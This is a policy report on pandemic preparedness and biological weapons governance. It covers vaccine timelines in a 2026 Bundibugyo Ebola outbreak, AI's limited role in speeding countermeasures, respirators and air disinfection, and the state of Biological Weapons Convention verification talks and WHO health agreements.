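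The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released, according to *What will it take?* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. By then, the world had recorded more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022).

To make a vaccine, scientists first choose which part of the virus to show the immune system. A manufacturer makes a small batch, and researchers test it in animals. They then test its safety and the immune response in a few dozen volunteers in a Phase 1 trial, and run a much larger trial to find out whether it prevents disease. Regulators review the results, factories increase production and health services deliver the doses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies overlapped many of these steps, and governments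 paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

The Mission would move as much of this work as possible to the years before an outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each dangerous virus family. Manufacturers would maintain *platforms*, which are production methods that stay largely the same from one vaccine to the next. Trial organisers and regulators would agree on procedures in advance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this readiness a "warm start".

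### An Ebola epidemic tests the plan

On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic of 2014–16, and there was no approved vaccine for it. By 29 November Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The outbreak was a fairly easy test of the Mission, because scientists had studied related viruses for more than a decade.

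The table covers the first COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised and the first Bundibugyo vaccine to be given to people. The COVID-19 count starts from the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and the Bundibugyo count starts from the emergency declaration.

| Milestone | Pfizer-BioNTech, COVID-19 | Oxford, Bundibugyo |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer vaccinated | Day 103 | Day 68 |
| Large efficacy trial begins | Day 198 | Day 197 |
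| First authorisation | Day 326 | None by early December |

The Oxford vaccine started quickly, though slightly slower than Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which was first given to a volunteer on day 65. The Oxford vaccine then lost its early lead over Pfizer-BioNTech's. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses within two weeks of receiving the materials, and IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* reported a stockpile of 620,000 doses by the end of July. But the first participant in the efficacy trial wasn't dosed until 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Getting early trial results, expert review and approval for the larger trial took the four months in between.

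CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) describes other delays. Few laboratories could run the necessary animal tests at first. Researchers had to wait for cross-border agreements and transport before they could use existing blood samples from Ebola survivors. By late August, donors had paid out $333.2 million of the $518 million that WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention wanted for the wider response.

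Even a finished vaccine would have been hard to deliver, because health workers have to find a patient before they can vaccinate the patient's contacts. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, warn that surveillance and contact tracing in Congo were far too weak to support a vaccine rollout.

Ervebo, a vaccine licensed years earlier against a different Ebola virus, offered a faster option than developing a new one. WHO's advisers declined to prioritise it in May, but on 31 July they recommended a trial, after new data suggested it might also protect against Bundibugyo virus (IPPS, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, 2026). The trial began in October. If Ervebo works, starting the trial in May would have helped more than any effort to speed up the new vaccines.

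Treatment research moved faster. A trial of an antibody and the antiviral drug remdesivir enrolled 200 patients within 14 weeks, the fastest start of any randomised trial of Ebola treatments. Researchers can test a drug on people who are already ill, but to test a vaccine they have to wait for some participants to fall ill. WHO had also listed three diagnostic tests for emergency use by day 100, including one that screens for the whole virus family.

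### What AI could shorten

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, about 0.5% of the 326 days, so even instant design would have saved less than two days. IPPS writes that AI is cutting development "from years to months". That may be true of laboratory discovery, but not of the whole process of getting a vaccine to clinics.

AI could save more time before an outbreak. It can help scientists choose vaccine targets for many virus families and predict which strains will spread. VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better strains for the influenza vaccine than WHO did in nine of ten past seasons. That is useful evidence, but scientists have decades of data on influenza and would have almost none on an unfamiliar virus.

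Efficacy trials are the hardest part to speed up, even with better software, because they have to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech measured 95% efficacy from 170 cases among roughly 43,000 participants. A trial that needs about 150 cases and has 15,000 unvaccinated participants would take about a month if 1% of them fall ill each month, but ten months if only 0.1% do. The Congo trial shortens the wait by enrolling contacts of confirmed patients, because contacts are much more likely to catch the disease.

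A reliable immune marker would help more. If scientists knew what antibody level protects people, regulators could authorise a vaccine based on blood tests, without waiting for infections. Researchers at Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using AI to look for such markers. CEPI reported in August that it still could not quickly measure an immune response to Bundibugyo.

Manufacturing and distribution add further delays. Manufacturers in poorer countries wait a long time for enzymes, lipids and single-use equipment, according to IPPS. Distribution of COVID-19 vaccines was very unequal. By the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

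### Respirators and essential services

Until vaccines arrive, other measures have to slow an outbreak. In the earlier detection example, the faster system prompts a response when 2,700 of a city's million residents have caught a virus that doubles every four days. If it kept doubling at that rate, the virus would run out of people to infect in about five weeks. If respirators, cleaner air and fewer contacts lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, about 86,000 people would have caught it 100 days after the response began.

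An N95 respirator that seals against the face filters at least 95% of test particles, regardless of which virus the particles carry. Trials of real use show smaller benefits, mainly because people wear masks only part of the time. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, distributing surgical masks raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 11%. A 2022 trial of about 1,000 health workers found COVID-19 in 9.3% of those assigned N95s and 10.5% of those assigned medical masks, a difference too small to rule out chance. Many of the infected workers probably caught the virus away from patients, when they had their masks or respirators off.

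Supply is the other constraint. In early 2020 US officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirators in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. Buying in a crisis is also expensive. Britain's health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in 2020–21 and wrote off £8.7 billion of it, including £4.7 billion because prices later fell.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make a stockpile more practical. If 20 million essential workers each used one disposable respirator a day, they would need two billion in 100 days. Buying each worker a reusable one would cost $600 million, assuming a price of $30. The government would have to arrange spare filters and fitting beforehand, because a badly sealed respirator gives much less protection.

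Other people's survival also depends on these workers. In spring 2020, outbreaks among staff helped push American beef and pork processing down to about 60% of its level a year earlier. Farmers had plenty of animals, but the plants did not have enough healthy workers. A deadlier virus could cause similar shortages at power stations or water treatment plants, and workers might stay home out of fear before they fell ill. Continuity plans therefore need trained substitutes, protected workplaces and paid sick leave.

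### Cleaner air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while filters trap particles from air that stays in the room. High-efficiency (HEPA) filters remove at least 99.97% of particles at a standard test size. If a room gets two air changes an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more, the average concentration of virus falls to about a third. People talking face to face would benefit less, because they breathe one another's air before the filter can clean it.

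In a study of primary schools in Georgia in 2020, those that improved ventilation had 39% fewer COVID-19 cases than those that did not. Those schools may also have taken more of other precautions, so ventilation probably explains only part of the difference. Portable filters can arrive within days, but many older buildings need new fans or ducts before they can use strong filters throughout.

Germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes while they are still in the air. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were running in the ward. In a 2025 trial in Australian care homes, infections were 9% lower with the lamps, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. Lamps in shared spaces cannot prevent infections that residents catch elsewhere.

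Conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers point them away from people. Far-UVC uses shorter wavelengths that barely penetrate skin or eyes, so it could disinfect the air around people directly. Siddiqui and Pannu (2026), in *Glycol vapor pathogen disinfection*, consider it likely to be safe. They note that the lamps are still expensive and a room needs several.

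Glycol vapour is a cheaper but less proven way to disinfect air. Glycols are common chemicals found in cosmetics and stage fog. As vapour, they dissolve into the droplets that carry microbes and appear to damage the microbes' membranes or proteins. Chamber experiments show strong effects on influenza and coronaviruses. Viruses without an outer envelope are usually harder to inactivate, but one used in testing still lost about 99% to 99.9% of its infectivity.

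Those results may not carry over to ordinary buildings. In one simulated office, the vapour worked best at 55% humidity and less well with more ventilation or better filters, so adding it to a well-ventilated room might achieve little. Its safety is also uncertain. The chamber test against the hardier virus used about 1.2 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre. Studies of stage workers linked glycol fog, which differs from vapour, to throat irritation and reduced lung function at a lower average exposure of 0.49 milligrams per cubic metre. Both figures are well below the workplace limit of 10, but nobody has tested years of continuous exposure in people with asthma.

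Doctors tried glycols in hospital wards in the 1940s, and *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* describes similar trials in barracks. More than eighty years later, the evidence for using glycols still comes mostly from laboratory work.

How well each of these methods works depends on how the pathogen spreads. Ebola passes mainly through direct contact with body fluids, so cleaner air would have done little to limit the Bundibugyo epidemic. Respirators and clean air are the best general protection against the airborne diseases most likely to cause a pandemic, but hospitals still need gloves, clean water and safe ways to isolate patients.

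### Preparedness in 2026

IPPS concluded in January that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for its priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in 2024, excluding two diseases newly added to the count. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous assessment. The US government was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, so a change in US policy can stall much of the world's work on them.

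That change came in 2025, when the US government ended 22 projects on mRNA vaccines and treatments, with contracts worth up to about $500 million. It also closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. Cutting mRNA work removes one of the fastest ways to respond to an unfamiliar virus. Moderna's Bundibugyo candidate, one of only two new vaccines to reach human trials in the first 100 days, uses mRNA.

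The White House pandemic office, which Congress created in 2022, also lost nearly all its staff in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls on the president to restore that capacity and update national strategies. The US government does not publish a full inventory of its emergency stockpile, so outsiders can't easily judge how much equipment is ready. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that American drug makers increasingly depend on China for ingredients, so a crisis could interrupt supplies of ordinary medicines too.

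Other governments are filling part of the gap. Britain pledged up to £100 million ($134 million) and Norway $106 million to CEPI's 2027–2031 programme (CEPI, 2026). That is about $2 per person in Britain and $19 in Norway over the five years. In August CEPI needed $128 million for Bundibugyo vaccines alone. Britain also bought more than five million doses of H5 bird flu vaccine in 2024, which would be a useful start against that virus but wouldn't help against most others.

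Moderna has built factories in Britain, Canada and Australia, and the European Union has set up a hub to move prototype vaccines through early trials. Japan is preparing plants that can switch from ordinary biological drugs to emergency vaccines by 2028. This model is sensible because a factory that makes something useful every year keeps its staff and suppliers.

### Does AI favour defence?

Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped draft the 2010 guidance on DNA screening, made the call in Issues in Science and Technology for more attention to AI's solutions. He recalls that the people behind that guidance worked much harder on what customers were ordering than on why. He would now include experts in logistics and customer relationships. A bipartisan biodefence commission at the Atlantic Council likewise made AI its sixteenth technology priority in July, and wants investment in AI for detecting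 outbreaks, tracing their source and developing countermeasures.

Natural microbes face trade-offs between how easily they spread, how deadly they are and how long they survive outside the body. Scharfman and Strahle, who think AI speeds up attackers more than physical defences, also fear that AI-assisted engineering could free pathogens from these trade-offs, though this is still a hypothesis.

The Bundibugyo timeline supports the critics' argument about speed. Defenders had a design and hundreds of thousands of doses months before they could begin the efficacy trial. They also have to show that a vaccine is safe for healthy people, while attackers face no such requirement. For now, AI helps defenders most with work they can do before an outbreak, and they lose that advantage if governments do not pay for the trials.

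A redesigned virus might escape a vaccine, but respirators and filters largely avoid this problem because they catch the particles that carry the virus, whatever its genetic sequence. If AI makes future threats harder to predict, governments should move some of their money towards defences that do not depend on predicting them.

### What is worth buying for natural outbreaks alone

Prototype vaccines, trial networks and agreements on sharing samples are worth their cost even if no deliberate attack ever happens. The Bundibugyo epidemic has killed more than 6,000 people, and the preparations that were missing would have cost little compared with the emergency response. Testing existing vaccines against related viruses before an outbreak should come first, because if one works, its doses could be used from the first day.

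Reusable respirators for health and essential workers are another good purchase, since they would help in any airborne epidemic and cost far less before a shortage. Better ventilation and filters make sense in hospitals, care homes and crowded schools, especially when owners are already replacing equipment. In a hypothetical classroom where a filter costs $250 a year and saves each of 25 pupils half a sick day a year, the school would pay $20 per sick day avoided, before counting any benefit from less smoke or pollen. A smaller effect would weaken the case, but pupils would benefit every winter.

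This evidence does not yet justify widespread use of far-UVC or glycol vapours. Governments should fund large trials of both in places such as care homes, measuring infections and side effects through at least one winter. If glycols proved safe only for short periods, governments could still stockpile them for emergencies.

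## Can international agreements work when many countries and private actors have the capability?

Even a country that equips every hospital with respirators and filters can import a disease from a place with no inspectors. Governments have tried to agree on common rules, mainly through the Biological Weapons Convention and two agreements on health emergencies. These agreements bind states, but companies, universities and individuals hold much of the new capability. Talks on strengthening the Convention began in 2023 and are due to end on 11 December 2026, but they could still fail.

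### What a treaty between states still does

Private actors such as terrorists and start-ups don't sign treaties, and their work can cross borders in ways that no single government sees. If an AI company, its customer and a cloud laboratory are in three different countries, each government can regulate only the part of the work done on its own territory.

The Convention applies to private actors indirectly, through national law. Article IV requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities within its territory, so a government that knowingly tolerates a private weapons laboratory violates the treaty. Britain passed a law to meet this obligation in 1974 and the United States did so in 1990, and both laws allow life sentences. Prosecutors can use such laws against private individuals, but only in countries that have passed them and can enforce them.

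The Convention also sets a norm against biological weapons. No government now admits to having them, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that hiding a programme tends to make it work badly. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the negotiations, credits the Convention with a major part in keeping these weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the weapons' unpredictability also deters governments.

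Finally, the Convention gives states a legal basis for acting against a violator. A party can call a meeting of the parties or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. In the Council, only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and ten others abstained. The procedure gave other governments a way to reject a poorly supported accusation. But any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself, so the procedure is weakest against the most powerful states.

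### Why the verification talks failed in 2001

The Convention did not provide for inspectors. In 1994 its parties set up a negotiating group, which drafted a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. He argued that the protocol would not improve confidence that states were complying, would do little to deter violators, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

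The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that discussion of verification largely stagnated afterwards, and describes the Convention as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 2021 the United States proposed a working group on measures that could include ways to better assure that parties comply, according to CBW Events. At the 2022 review conference, a meeting held about every five years, the parties created a working group on seven topics, including verification, science, transparency and international cooperation.

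### One week left to agree

The group missed its first target when it ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026. By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, counting passages they had accepted only informally. The remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes.

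| Issue | Main disagreement | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Importing countries want to challenge refused licences, while exporters want the final say | Partly agreed |
| Verification | Whether future measures could be legally binding | Most of the list of topics for further talks agreed |
| Science advice | Who should receive the reports, and how often | Annual reports to all parties agreed |
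| Cooperation fund | Whether donors that are not parties, such as the EU, could contribute | Open |
| Decisions in the new bodies | What role consensus should play | Set aside |

The group works by consensus, so one country can block the report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also held out in August, including on the cooperation fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

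The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the next review conference, which is due in 2027 and will consider whatever the group has agreed.

Agreement in December would not create inspections. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an early version from that October, proposed another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. The chair has suggested letting the 2027 conference put some other decisions into effect immediately. The draft would also expand the Convention's permanent staff from four people to seven, compared with about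 500 at the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Can inspectors verify compliance?

The case against verification has grown stronger in one respect since 2001, because more places have equipment that could be used to make weapons. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and an honest company has good reasons to keep inspectors away from its methods. Paxton doubts that anyone can infer intent from the use of a biological tool, and he writes in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that a state's intent depends on its long-term strategy, which is set outside the laboratory.

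Random inspections would also be less likely to find a hidden weapons programme as capability spread. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites a year and one site hides a programme. If there are 200 possible sites, they have a 50% chance of visiting that site within a year and about a 97% chance within five. If there are 10,000, the chances fall to 1% and about 5%, even assuming inspectors know every site and recognise what they see.

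Supporters of verification reply that inspectors could use other evidence, such as trade records, instead of choosing at random or relying on equipment alone. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, for example, UN inspectors compared the country's imports of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, with what its hospitals and laboratories could have used, and found that tonnes were unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it did not admit that it had put them into weapons until after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors found important evidence in ordinary trade records, but it took them four years, even with far more access than a country would normally accept.

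This is encouraging for checks on large state programmes, which need staff, money, testing and supplies over several years. The same methods would be nearly useless against a small group working in a rented house. Verification should therefore be judged by whether it makes a state programme riskier and slower. Police and domestic regulators will still have to deal with small groups.

AI might help check countries' declarations. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, a critical commentary, found no official text of the speech on American government websites. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such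 a system could build trust by helping parties collect, compare and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. For example, software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and imports and flag a mismatch, but inspectors would still need permission to visit the site. At the August talks, nearly a year after Trump's speech, American delegates questioned references to legally binding measures.

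### Health agreements without the United States

The International Health Regulations require countries to report serious outbreaks whatever the cause, so they apply without anyone having to prove intent. Amendments adopted in 2024 took effect on 19 September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. They add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the existing international emergency, and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. They also set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for this work. A government that reports late still faces no penalty, so the system depends on countries expecting help when they report.

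The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to make that help more reliable, but it is not yet in force. WHO's member states adopted the main text at the World Health Assembly in May 2025 and left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers that joined the system would give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share.

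Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still working on it when they closed their eighth meeting on 18 September. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

The annex also complicates proposals to restrict pathogen data. A country that shares sequences in exchange for vaccines will reasonably object if its own scientists have to wait for access to the resulting datasets. Data managers could avoid some of this conflict by approving researchers in the contributing countries in advance.

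The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had already rejected the amended Regulations and stopped negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement. It had been WHO's largest funder, contributing about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, and WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. American drug companies could still join the vaccine-sharing system by contract, but their government will have no vote on its rules. The United States can arrange to exchange outbreak information with individual countries. However, it would need many such deals to replace a system that covers nearly every country, and an outbreak may begin in a country with which it has no deal.

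### Countries that cannot enforce what they sign

All these agreements assume that governments can carry them out. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of Africa's main biosafety bodies and a selection of national laws and strategies. It describes a shortage of trained inspectors, uneven laboratory accreditation, agencies with overlapping or disconnected duties, and heavy reliance on foreign digital platforms.

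The reviewed rules mostly treat biological danger as physical. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention certifies people in containment engineering and laboratory safety, but has no certified training in auditing AI design tools or screening DNA sequences. AI strategies in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya cover innovation and the economy but not AI-assisted biological design. Data protection laws focus on personal privacy.

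Because the study relies on documents, it shows what the rules omit but provides less evidence of how well inspectors do their jobs. US rules have some of the same gaps, but a rich country can hire specialists to fill them, while a small agency may have to take staff away from ordinary laboratory safety. Masisi and colleagues therefore recommend adding AI questions to existing biosafety reviews, training key staff and setting basic expectations for DNA screening before building new institutions. This makes sense because a government without enough inspectors for its present laboratories will gain little from another law.

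The gap affects the negotiations. In August, some small delegations had only one person available much of the time, and they privately told CBW Events that they could not follow all the parallel meetings.

### The complaint about access

Many developing countries suspect that rich ones cite security to protect their lead in biotechnology. They can point to Article X of the Convention, which gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins note that each state interprets for itself what Article X requires. Exporting countries can reply that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone obtain biological weapons. Earlier review conferences called for effective export controls but warned parties not to use them to restrict peaceful transfers.

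A hypothetical vaccine company in a poor country may therefore wait months for a fermenter that a European rival can buy in a week. The exporter may have a genuine reason for caution, but the company cannot judge that if nobody explains the refusal. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the issues that remained deeply contested after August. Exporters could keep the final decision and still reduce the grievance by setting deadlines, explaining their decisions where secrecy allows, and publishing how often they refuse each country.

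Money would also help. The planned cooperation mechanism would connect countries that need training or equipment with those that can provide them. Delegates first discussed compulsory contributions to its fund, then moved to voluntary ones to win wider agreement. The Netherlands told the August session that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. A fund that depends on voluntary contributions may stay small, which would give developing countries less reason to accept new controls.

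### Markets, standards and talks between rivals

Governments of large markets can act before every party to the Convention agrees, by setting conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. The German DNA supplier, for example, improved its screening to keep American customers. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Such rules can work quickly, but the countries whose companies must follow them have no say in them, and a supplier with no customers in the large market can ignore them.

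Technical standards are easier to share. If regulators in several countries accept the same test of DNA screening software, a supplier can pass it once, and small countries do not have to design their own. But a standard has little effect until a law, an insurer or a large buyer requires it. Sabra and colleagues, who consulted 13 experts, recommend combining treaties with more flexible rules, training and monitoring. The panel is too small to show what specialists generally think, but the combination is sensible because each part can continue if another stalls.

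An agreement between just the United States and China could achieve a lot, because together they have more than half of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA and develop most of the leading AI models. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May to hold new talks on AI safety. In September they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to AI risks in general and does not mention biology. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

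The US and China have since announced no official agreement on AI and biology, but unofficial talks have gone further. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in such talks for seven years, discusses the two sides' shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks. The incident channel would be a natural place to start. Each government could name a biosecurity contact and agree on which events to report, such as the theft of a model with dangerous biological abilities or a worrying DNA order between the two countries. This would be easier to accept than inspections because neither government would have to reveal its own defence work.

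### What progress would look like

By the end of 2027, the review conference should have started the science and cooperation mechanisms with staff and funding, and given the verification group a deadline well before 2032. More countries should also be filing the Convention's yearly declarations, which only about half of the parties now submit.

The argument over verification needs better evidence, and governments could start collecting it without a treaty. Volunteer countries could let international teams inspect vaccine factories and research laboratories without telling them which sites were hiding a harmless simulated violation. The organisers would publish how many violations the inspectors found, how many honest sites they wrongly suspected, and whether companies lost any secrets. The objections the United States raised in 2001 would look much stronger if inspectors did little better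 than chance even with trade records and staff interviews. If they found most violations and rarely accused an honest site, opponents would have to rely mainly on arguments about cost and lost secrecy.

If the Geneva talks collapse, willing countries could still run these trials. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have already begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. It calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Working through the Protocol could support better investigations of alleged attacks, but the Protocol does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons.
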